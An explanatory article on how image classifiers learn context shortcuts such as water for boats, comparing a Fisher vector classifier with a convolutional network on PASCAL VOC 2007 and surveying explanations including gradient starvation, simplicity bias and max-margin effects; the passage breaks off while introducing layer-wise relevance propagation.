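# Context shortcuts in image classifiers: when water stands in for the boat and sky for the aeroplane

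## What a context shortcut is, and the two kinds of classifier compared

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "boat", "horse" or "chair". A higher score means greater confidence that the photograph contains that object. Developers usually train classifiers on whole photographs, with labels that record that a boat is present but not where it is. Most photographs of boats also show water, so a classifier can do well on boats by responding to the water. Such a classifier will also give a high "boat" score to a photograph of empty sea.

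A *context cue* is something in an image, outside the target object, that is statistically associated with the object's class. Water is a context cue for boats, sky for aeroplanes, and rail tracks for trains. A *context shortcut* is a learned rule that predicts the class from context cues. It fails when the cue appears without the object, as in a picture of empty sea, or when the object appears without the cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ship in dry dock, which a person would still recognise as a ship but a classifier might not.

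Relying on context is one form of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. Its examples include a network that misclassifies cows because they are standing on a beach, and one that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Shortcuts can do well on benchmarks because the training and test photographs normally come from a random split of the same collection. If boats float on water in the training photographs, they also do in the test photographs, so a rule that detects water can score nearly as well as one that detects boats. Telling the two rules apart requires photographs with a different mix of objects and backgrounds.

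An *artefact cue* comes from how people collected or processed the data and is unrelated to the scene. Examples include a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph and the padding that makes an oblong picture square. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to detect which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and made passable predictions from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Context cues are harder to judge because the context is related to the object, as water is to boats.

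Using context is often sensible, because a photograph with water in it is more likely to contain a boat. If the boat is far off in haze, or half hidden behind a pier, a good classifier relies on the water because the boat itself is hard to identify. If the sea is in plain view and empty, the boat score should fall however much water there is, but a classifier with a context shortcut keeps it high. People use context too, and react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but as Geirhos and colleagues note, removing the surroundings changes people's answers much less than it changes a network's.

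PASCAL VOC was for years the standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, explains that the organisers marked some objects as "difficult" and left them out of the scoring because they were small, badly lit or impossible to identify without a good deal of context. The paper also examines what entries to the 2007 competition had learned. The organisers ranked the test photographs by how confidently five of the submitted methods reported a chair, then looked at the five highest-ranking photographs without one. All five showed indoor scenes where one would expect chairs, but only one contained a sofa, the object most easily mistaken for a chair. The five photographs had median ranks from 31 to 67 in a test set of 4,952, ahead of most of the 417 photographs that do contain chairs. The organisers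 thought the classifiers had probably learned the settings where chairs appear rather than what a chair looks like.

One of those five methods was an early relative of the Fisher vector classifier, which describes a photograph by averaging statistics over many small patches. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared a later version with a deep network, using relevance heatmaps, which give each pixel a share of the classifier's score. They concluded that the Fisher vector classifier relies on context while the network responds to the object. Both models are now outdated. The Fisher vector classifier was among the best methods just before deep networks became dominant, and the network is a small one from the start of that period. But the claim is about the models' design, so judging it requires knowing how each one computes a score from pixels.

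### PASCAL VOC 2007 and average precision

PASCAL VOC ran every year from 2005 to 2012. The 2007 collection holds 9,963 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 24,640 annotated objects. There are 20 classes:

- vehicles: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike, train
- animals: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep
- household objects: bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa, television or monitor
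- people

The organisers set aside 5,011 photographs for training and validation, including 181 with boats, and 4,952 for testing, including 172 with boats.

Annotators drew a bounding box, an upright rectangle, around the visible part of every object. This shape fits a bus well but an aeroplane at take-off badly, because much of the box is then sky. The classification task needs only a yes or no for each class in each photograph, and the two classifiers in the 2016 study trained on those image-level labels alone. The study used the boxes afterwards to measure how much of the score fell outside the object.

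The organisers wanted ordinary people's snapshots, and they used an automated search to keep researchers' tastes from biasing the selection. But the search words for "boat" included "water", "river", "lake", "beach" and "marina" as well as "ship" and "ferry". The annotators also discarded photographs that contained none of the 20 classes, so a picture of the sea could enter the collection only if it also showed a boat, a bird, a swimmer or something else on the list. The test set therefore holds few of the pictures that would reveal whether a classifier relies on water to identify boats.

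The organisers score a classifier by *average precision* (AP), one class at a time. The classifier's scores for "boat" put all the test photographs in order, from most to least boat-like. At any point down this list, recall is the fraction of all boat photographs that have turned up so far, and precision is the fraction of the photographs so far that really show a boat. Write $p(\tilde r)$ for the precision at recall $\tilde r$. The 2007 rules average over eleven levels of recall:

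$$AP=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}\;\max_{\tilde r\ge r}\,p(\tilde r)$$

Taking the maximum smooths out small wiggles in the curve. The mean of the 20 values is the *mean average precision* (mAP). Values for different classes are hard to compare directly, because a random ordering already gets 43.4% for "person", which appears in many of the photographs, and only 4.4% for "bottle".

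Average precision depends only on the order of the ranked list, so a boat photograph that ranks high because of its water adds as much to the score as one that ranks high because of its hull.

### The Fisher vector classifier

The Fisher vector belongs to the bag-of-visual-words family, which treats a picture somewhat as a word count treats a text, recording how much of each thing there is but not the order. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) sets out the theory. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2016) took their settings from the published toolkit of Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011), whose paper *The devil is in the details* reported that the Fisher encoding was the best of five patch encodings on average on PASCAL VOC 2007.

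**Patches.** The program shrinks the photograph until neither side exceeds 480 pixels and converts it to grey. It then computes a SIFT descriptor every few pixels, for patches of four sizes. Each descriptor is a list of 128 numbers recording how strongly, and in which directions, brightness changes within the patch. The patches overlap heavily, averaging about 69,000 per photograph in the 2016 study. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, cuts each list from 128 numbers to $D=80$. Because the program discards colour, the classifier can detect water by its ripples and glare but not by its blueness.

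**Vocabulary.** Before any classifier exists, the program fits a Gaussian mixture model to descriptors from the training photographs. The model describes the 80-dimensional cloud of descriptors as a sum of $K=256$ bell-shaped clusters. Cluster $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ (the fraction of all descriptors it accounts for), a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. One cluster may gather ripples, another foliage, another straight dark edges, but nobody names them and the fit makes no use of the class labels. These clusters are the "visual words". A descriptor $l$ can belong partly to several, in proportions

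$$\gamma_k(l)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(l;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(l;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the bell-shaped (Gaussian) density.

**Statistics.** For every descriptor and every cluster the program computes a count, a shift and a spread:

$$\Psi_{\pi_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\big(\gamma_k(l)-\pi_k\big)$$

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

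$$\Psi_{\sigma_k}(l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\gamma_k(l)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{(l-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right)$$

The count is positive if the descriptor belongs to the cluster more than an average descriptor does. The shift gives the direction in which the descriptor lies off the cluster's centre, and the spread is positive where it lies further out than is usual for that cluster. Up to scaling, these are the derivatives of the mixture model's log-likelihood, so they express how the model's parameters would have to move to fit this one descriptor better. The count is a single number per cluster, while the shift and the spread have 80 each, which makes $(1+2D)K = 41{,}216$ numbers in all. (Chatfield and colleagues leave the count out of their definition, which removes 256 of them.)

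**Averaging.** The program then takes the mean over all descriptors in the photograph, $x=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\Psi(l)$, where $L$ is the set of descriptors. This is the step at which the object loses its outline. The mean is the same whatever order the patches come in, so it keeps no record of which patches lay on the boat. Suppose the boat covers 15% of the descriptors. Then

$$x = 0.15\,\bar\Psi_{\text{boat}} + 0.85\,\bar\Psi_{\text{surroundings}}$$

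and 85% of the weight in the average belongs to patches that show no boat.

That figure overstates the case a little. Sánchez and colleagues show that patches typical of photographs in general roughly cancel out, because the mixture model already fits them as well as it can and the derivatives they contribute average to about zero. Whatever makes this photograph unlike the average one remains. That includes unusual surroundings as well as the object, so the background is not removed in the ordinary sense. Water counts as unusual here because fewer than one training photograph in 25 has a boat.

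Suppose a photograph has 1,000 descriptors, 150 of them on the boat. Of the 1,000, 600 fall in a "ripple" cluster and 100 in a "hull edge" cluster. Each cluster has a weight of 0.02, meaning it holds 2% of descriptors across photographs in general. The averaged count is $(0.60-0.02)/\sqrt{0.02}\approx 4.1$ for ripples and $(0.10-0.02)/\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.57$ for hull edges. A third cluster with the same weight that holds exactly 2% of this photograph's descriptors has a count of zero.

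**Regions.** Some information about position remains. The toolkit computes one such average for the whole photograph, one for each of three horizontal stripes and one for each of four quadrants, then joins the eight results into a vector of about 330,000 numbers. The entries for ripples in the bottom stripe are therefore different from those for ripples in the top stripe. This improves accuracy, but it also allows a rule as specific as "ripples at the bottom of the picture".

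**Normalisation.** Power normalisation replaces each entry by the square root of its size and keeps the sign, so the largest values dominate less. In the invented example, the ripple count drops from 4.1 to about 2.0 and the hull count rises from 0.57 to 0.75, so the ripple count goes from about seven times the hull count to less than three times. L2 normalisation then divides the vector by its length. Sánchez and colleagues argue that this keeps small objects from counting for too little, because it cancels the effect of how much of the photograph is generic. But it scales the water and the boat by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

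**Scoring.** Last comes a linear support vector machine, one for each class. It multiplies every entry of the normalised vector $\phi(x)$ by a learned weight and adds the results up:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_d w_d\,\phi(x)_d$$

Everything before this point is the same for all 20 classes. Only the weights $w_d$ and the offset $b$ depend on the labels, so the sign and size of the weights on the ripple entries determine whether ripples count towards "boat".

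### The convolutional network

A deep network consists of layers of simple units and has no separate vocabulary. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs from the layer below and applies a fixed function $g$ to it, $x_j=g\big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\big)$. In the network of the 2016 study, $g$ sets negative sums to zero.

In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small window, and units at different positions share the same set of weights, called a *filter*. Sliding the filter across the picture gives a map of where its pattern occurs. Filters in the lowest layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour (this network receives colour, unlike the Fisher vector classifier), and those in higher layers respond to arrangements of the patterns that lower filters detect. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. This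 makes the map coarser and lets a pattern move by a few pixels without changing the outcome.

A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the picture that can influence the unit, and it grows from layer to layer. The 2016 study used the reference model from the software package Caffe, which takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels and has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A unit in the lowest layer covers a square 11 pixels wide. By the fifth layer the square is 163 pixels wide, and after the last pooling step it is 195. A unit at that stage that responds to boats can therefore also be influenced by much of the surrounding sea. The fully connected layers then combine the responses from all positions, and the last of them gives one score per class.

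The network can represent shape, which averaged patches cannot. A filter can respond only to a mast above a hull, because the layers below it roughly preserve the position of each. The labels also affect all the network's weights, which training changes in small steps that each reduce the error on a batch of labelled photographs. In the Fisher vector classifier, the labels affect only the final weighted sum.

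A network of this size has far too many weights for 5,011 photographs to determine. The usual remedy is *pre-training*, which means first training the network on a larger collection, here more than a million photographs in the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. *Fine-tuning* then adapts it to the new task. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that they replaced the 1,000 outputs with 20 and continued training on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, padded the shorter side by repeating the border pixels, and cut out the four corners and the centre, each also in mirror image. This gave 115,300 training pictures, which the network went through about 33 times in 15,000 steps of 256 pictures each. None of the training pictures should have been test pictures, because the organisers started an entirely new collection in 2008 and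 added to it from 2009 onwards, according to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues.

The two models differ in training data as well as design. The Fisher vector classifier was trained only on the 5,011 photographs from 2007.

### What image-level labels leave open

For all these differences, both models learn by reducing the same kind of error, the hinge loss. Let $y_{n,c}$ be $+1$ if photograph $n$ contains class $c$ and $-1$ if it does not, and let $f_c$ be the model's score for that class. The loss is

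$$\sum_{n}\sum_{c}\max\big(0,\;1-y_{n,c}\,f_c(\text{photograph } n)\big)$$

to which the support vector machine adds a penalty on large weights. A boat photograph contributes nothing to the loss once its score for "boat" reaches 1. The formula has no term for where in the picture the score came from. Bounding boxes do not appear in it, and a score of 1 from the water is worth as much as a score of 1 from the hull.

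One could use the bounding boxes in training, for example by cropping tightly around each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose not to in 2016, because they wanted to see how much the network would use context when it was available. Their crops, 227 pixels on a side from a 256-pixel square, keep almost 80% of the padded picture, including the surroundings. Pre-training supplies no boxes either, since an ImageNet class label also applies to the whole photograph. The network's layers can represent the outline of a hull, but the loss does not directly favour the outline over the water.

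## How training turns a background into evidence for a class

Take an invented training set of 1,000 photographs. Forty show boats, and 36 of those forty also show water. Of the other 960 photographs, 48 show water, because they contain ducks, swimmers or a dog on a beach. Water therefore appears in 90% of the boat photographs and 5% of the rest. The ratio of these two rates, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 18. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds of a boat before anyone looks for water:

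$$\frac{40}{960}\times\frac{0.90}{0.05}=0.75$$

Odds of 0.75 to 1 mean a probability of 43%. A direct count gives the same figure, since 36 of the 84 photographs that show water also show a boat. The probability that a photograph picked at random shows a boat is only 4%.

If we add 200 photographs of empty sea labelled "no boat", nine in ten boats are still on water, but water now appears in 248 of the 1,160 photographs without a boat, or 21%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 4.2, and the probability of a boat given water falls to 36 in 284, or 13%. PASCAL VOC contains few such photographs, which makes water look like better evidence for boats than it is.

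The value of a context cue therefore depends on the *contrast classes*, the other classes that the classifier must distinguish from the object. Suppose a street appears in 80% of car photographs, 75% of bicycle photographs and 2% of cat photographs. The street is strong evidence for a car over a cat, with a likelihood ratio of 40, but almost no evidence for a car over a bicycle, with a ratio of 1.07. A classifier that only had to separate cars from bicycles would have to rely almost entirely on the vehicles themselves. In PASCAL VOC, the "car" classifier has to separate cars from everything else, including sofas and sheep, so it still gives the street some weight. Boats are the extreme case because no other vehicle among the 20 classes travels on water.

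### Why a model might keep a cue it does not need

This arithmetic explains why a classifier would rely on water when the boat is barely visible, but not when the hull fills half the picture. Classifying by water alone gets 52 of the original 1,000 photographs wrong (4 boats without water and 48 other scenes with it). If every boat has a visible hull and nothing else does, classifying by the hull alone gets none wrong. Water adds no information once the hull is known, so the ideal classifier for this training set would give it no weight.

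In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this a perception task, meaning that something visible in the image determines the label and the shortcut adds no further information. Networks still learn shortcuts in such tasks. The proposed explanations all concern how training adjusts the weights, but they are not fully consistent with each other.

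### Gradient starvation

Unlike the two models in the 2016 comparison, which learned from the hinge loss, most networks learn from *cross-entropy*. The network converts its score $f$ into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, and the loss is $-\log p$ for a boat photograph and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. With $y=1$ for a boat and $y=0$ otherwise, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f}=p-y$$

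which is simply the prediction minus the label. If some weight multiplies the response $h$ of a hull detector, the slope for that weight is $(p-y)\,h$. The hull's weight therefore moves only as far as the prediction is still wrong, regardless of which feature has been making it right.

Suppose a network is trained to tell boats from cars on equal numbers of each, and water appears in 95% of the boat photographs and 5% of the car photographs. At the start $p=0.5$, so each boat contributes $-0.5$ to the gradient on the hull's weight. Once the network has learned to use only water, a boat on water has $p=0.95$ and contributes $-0.05$. A boat in dry dock contributes $-0.95$, but only one boat in twenty is in dry dock. The average size of the gradient over all boats is then $0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095$, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of that comes from the boats in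 dry dock.

The same calculation gives a milder result for the 1,000 photographs. Water alone justifies a probability of only 43%, so each boat on water still contributes $-0.57$. The push on the hull's weight is almost two-thirds of what it would be if the network predicted from the frequency of boats alone. The effect is severe when a cue almost determines the class, as in the two-class benchmarks that researchers build with correlations of 95%. A single cue rarely does that in an ordinary collection, although water, horizon and open sky together might come close.

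*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the name *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defined it formally. Each feature has a strength, set by the data and the network's starting weights, and feature A starves feature B if making A stronger lowers the trained network's final response to B. The paper proves that this happens under cross-entropy loss when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof covers two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

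In their simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units separates two interlocking groups of points on a plane with a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. Shifting the groups slightly, so that a straight line can just pass between them, makes the network separate them by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisers made no difference.

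They also used Colored MNIST, a set of artificially tinted handwritten digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The colour agrees with the label 80 to 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, well below guessing. Adding a penalty on the square of the score, which keeps predictions from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes, raised this to 68.4%. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0%. Networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4% on blank tinted images, so both had learned the colour, but with the penalty the shape of the digit could override it.

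This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because a quarter of the benchmark's labels are deliberately wrong. Shape therefore predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour is the better predictor in training, so any accurate classifier would use it. The researchers also tuned the penalty with access to the test conditions.

Their experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is closer to the case of the visible hull, because the label is whether the person has blond hair, which is visible in the image. The shortcut is gender, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training set. With ordinary training, the model classified 40% of blond men correctly. A version of the penalty raised this to 83% and lowered average accuracy by 3 points. But the result of ordinary training depends on the learning rate and weight decay. By tuning them, Puli and colleagues reached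 73% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and scores varied by more than 20 points between settings.

### Simple cues and easily extracted cues

Starvation requires the network to learn the water before the hull. One explanation for this order is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

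Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten MNIST digit in the top half and a small CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. Images in one class combined a 0 with a car, and those in the other combined a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy on 10,000 test images. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs changed neither the accuracy nor the distribution of the scores. Yet a network given only the photographs could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

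The digits were both simpler and slightly more predictive, so either property could explain why the networks relied on them. A further experiment on artificial data separated the two by combining a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy with many seven-band features that each allowed 100%. Small networks relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% on the test, although the same networks reached 100% once it was removed.

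*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer network, when the correlation is as strong as it can be, a linear shortcut outcompetes and eventually suppresses a true rule that depends on two inputs jointly. But a network may still represent information that its answers do not reflect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked images and finds that the CIFAR half does appear in the top-ranking components of what networks learn.

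Whether water is simpler than a hull, in Shah and colleagues' sense, nobody has measured. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use a broader notion that is easier to apply to photographs. They separate a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data each feature $i$ is a number $z_i$ whose sign indicates the class, and its predictivity is

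$$\rho_i=P\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

for labels of $+1$ and $-1$. They raise availability by multiplying the feature's contribution to the input, which leaves $\rho_i$ unchanged. They then compare the trained model's reliance on each feature with that of the statistically optimal classifier, so that sensible use of a correlated cue does not count as bias.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive (85% against 90%), and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. The same happened with images that each contained a circle and a square, where the colour of either shape indicated the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, and at an availability ratio of four to one it did so even when that shape was less predictive. A background often covers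 several times the area of the object, so its size may be part of the reason networks learn it.

Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a benchmark that sets birds against land or water. They made the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background agreed with the label. As agreement rose, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

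A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts both notions into one inequality. If the object has strength $\beta_c$, the shortcut has strength $\beta_s$, and the shortcut agrees with the label a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, the shortcut dominates early learning when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the object at 95% agreement, but five times as strong at 60%.

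### The max-margin argument

A network that learns to use the water first may still rely on it after further training, even though the hull is always a correct cue for the boat. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses linear classifiers to show why this can happen.

The *margin* on a training photograph is the score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. If some weights classify every training photograph correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly turns the weights towards the *max-margin* solution, which is the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every photograph a margin of at least 1. The support vector machine at the end of the Fisher vector classifier solves directly for something close to this.

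To rule out easier explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues restrict themselves to tasks that meet five conditions:

- the object's features determine the label without error
- those features have the same distribution in training and in testing
- within a class, the background is independent of what the object looks like
- the background takes only two values in training
- object and background reach the classifier as separate inputs

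If a single number describes the object, the max-margin classifier for such a task ignores the background, no matter how strong the correlation is. But real objects vary. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that separating the classes by the object requires larger weights as the number of training images grows, probably because larger sets contain harder examples. They assume this growth in the weights without proving it.

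It makes the background a way to economise. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the smallest object-only weights that work for the whole training set. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the size needed for just the exceptions, such as cows on sand. The exceptions are few, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller. Letting the background handle the typical photographs and keeping the object weights for the exceptions then takes smaller weights in total. With a background input of $+1$ or $-1$, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on the background satisfies

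$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1$$

If fitting the exceptions takes weights only 4% as large, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers the margin by 1.2, enough to misclassify any photograph that had the minimum margin of 1. If fitting the exceptions takes weights 90% as large, the background's weight is at most 0.11. In a test on digits with an added two-valued "background" input, the max-margin classifier's accuracy with the background reversed fell steadily as the correlation between background and class in the training data rose.

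They found a separate problem when training stops after a finite time. The earliest updates push the background's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of photographs in which background and label agree. Later updates can undo this, but the background's share of the score shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$, so going from $t=1{,}000$ to $t=1{,}000{,}000$ only halves the bound on that share. To isolate the effect, they made two copies of every image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied on the cue more than networks trained on the balanced one.

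In a harsher example from Puli and colleagues, the data contain one input that always predicts the label, a shortcut that predicts it 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 inputs of pure noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, then scored under 40% on a test set with the shortcut reversed. It had used the shortcut for the typical examples and in effect memorised the exceptions by fitting their noise. The model had fewer weights than examples, so having too many parameters was not the cause.

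### Where the explanations conflict

Shah and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the max-margin argument. A classifier that used both halves of the stacked images would have a larger margin than one that used only the digits, but the trained networks did not learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this could happen because a network can have a large margin in the space of its last hidden layer and a small one in the space of pixels. That is plausible, but it means that results about linear classifiers do not apply to pixels without further argument.

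Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training. They argue that it does not explain why a better feature fails to catch up, and that it cannot distinguish between the two useful inputs in their own example, which are equally simple. They also point out that their example violates an assumption of the starvation proof, yet the penalty on squared scores still works there. They attribute its success to pressure towards equal margins on all examples. On Waterbirds, four losses that encourage equal margins raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. The best of the four was Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty, whose success is consistent with both the starvation and equal-margin explanations.

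Controlling the margin does not remove the problem either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, for linear networks, the solution approaches the squared-error solution as the penalty grows. The squared-error solution still favours the shortcut when most of the training data contain it and examples vary within each group.

This variation may also explain why studies disagree about linear models. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had almost no availability bias, and proved this under the assumption that examples of a class differ very little. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, and Puli and colleagues found strong bias in a linear model with many noisy inputs. A Fisher vector has far more entries than the 2016 study had training photographs, so Puli and colleagues' result seems more relevant to that study's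 classifier.

Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism accounts for every failure, even in the simplest tasks, and the later work supports them. The amount of data also matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on each photograph. Suppose a water rule takes 100 bits to state and 0.2 bits per photograph to correct, while a hull rule takes 1,000 bits to state and needs no correction. The water rule gives the shorter description up to 4,500 photographs, and the hull rule does beyond that. Adding empty seascapes increases the bits needed to correct the water rule, so the switch comes sooner. More data can also make the hull rule lose its advantage. If complicated background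 details improve prediction further, a rule that includes them gives the shortest description once the collection is large enough, so the hull rule is favoured only within a range of sizes. On tinted digits with artificial watermarks, networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

### Changing the objective

A classifier trained on cross-entropy is *discriminative*. It learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, and can use any rule that yields the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested *generative classifiers*, which instead learn $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of an image given a class, and pick the class with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so once it has learned the water, it can still reduce its loss by learning the hull.

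For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify a photograph, the program adds random noise 100 times, has the model predict the noise under each class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. The discriminative networks were ResNets of three sizes. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and tuned them without information about the shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on ordinary test data and then on the hardest group or a new setting.

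| Benchmark | Unreliable cue | Discriminative (ordinary / hard) | Generative (ordinary / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| CelebA | gender | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | hospital | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | region and year | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | mention of a group | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

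The cleanest evidence about the objective comes from the text benchmark, where Li and colleagues could use one architecture of one size throughout. Accuracy on the hardest group was 35.7% when the model learned $p(y\mid x)$ and 61.4% when it learned $p(x\mid y)$. Better general features don't explain the gain, because a model that learned $p(y\mid x)$ and also learned to predict the text without the label reached only 35.4%. As the starvation account predicts, gradients from typical examples soon shrank towards zero in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

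The evidence is less clear for backgrounds. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet 26 million, although larger ResNets did no better. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a pre-trained encoder. With a simple substitute for that encoder, its Waterbirds figure dropped from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the discriminative result of 32.2%. That result is low compared with the 69.1% Puli and colleagues got from ordinary training without using group labels, and training from scratch probably accounts for much of the difference. Li and colleagues compared their method with a pre-trained network only on CelebA, where pre-training narrowed the gap slightly.

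On Waterbirds, the generative and discriminative models fall on the same line in a plot of accuracy on the hardest group against ordinary accuracy, so the generative model's gain on mismatched backgrounds is about what you would expect from its higher ordinary accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, it did better on the hardest group than that relationship would predict, but on CivilComments it lost 11 points of ordinary accuracy. In artificial data, the advantage disappeared when the object's own features became more variable, and the generative method did worse on both typical and exceptional examples.

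Running a diffusion model hundreds of times per photograph also takes too much computation for most uses. Every Waterbirds photograph contains a bird, so the result doesn't show whether a generative classifier would still label an empty sea "boat".

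## How relevance propagation assigns a score to each pixel

The relevance heatmaps in the 2016 study use *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) to divide a classifier's score among the pixels. A boat score of 4, for example, does not by itself show how much came from the hull and how much from the water. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for bag-of-words classifiers and neural networks. LRP needs only a trained classifier and one photograph, without bounding boxes or further training.

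The idea is simplest for a linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, where input $i$ adds exactly $w_i x_i$ to the score. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues take this product as the input's relevance. They contrast it with the weight alone, which measures how much the score would change if the input changed. A ripple detector's weight is the same for every photograph, but its relevance is zero for a photograph without ripples. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. The relevances add up to the score minus $b$.

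A deep network is not linear, but each of its units takes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a fixed function. LRP can therefore divide the relevance one unit at a time, from the output back to the pixels.

### Conservation

The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the score. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, and a unit's own relevance is the sum of everything it receives from above. *Conservation* means that every layer holds the same total:

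$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R_j^{(k+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(k)}=\dots=\sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $k$, and $R_p^{(1)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. The fixed function needs no separate rule. A unit that it has set to zero adds nothing to the layer above and receives no relevance.

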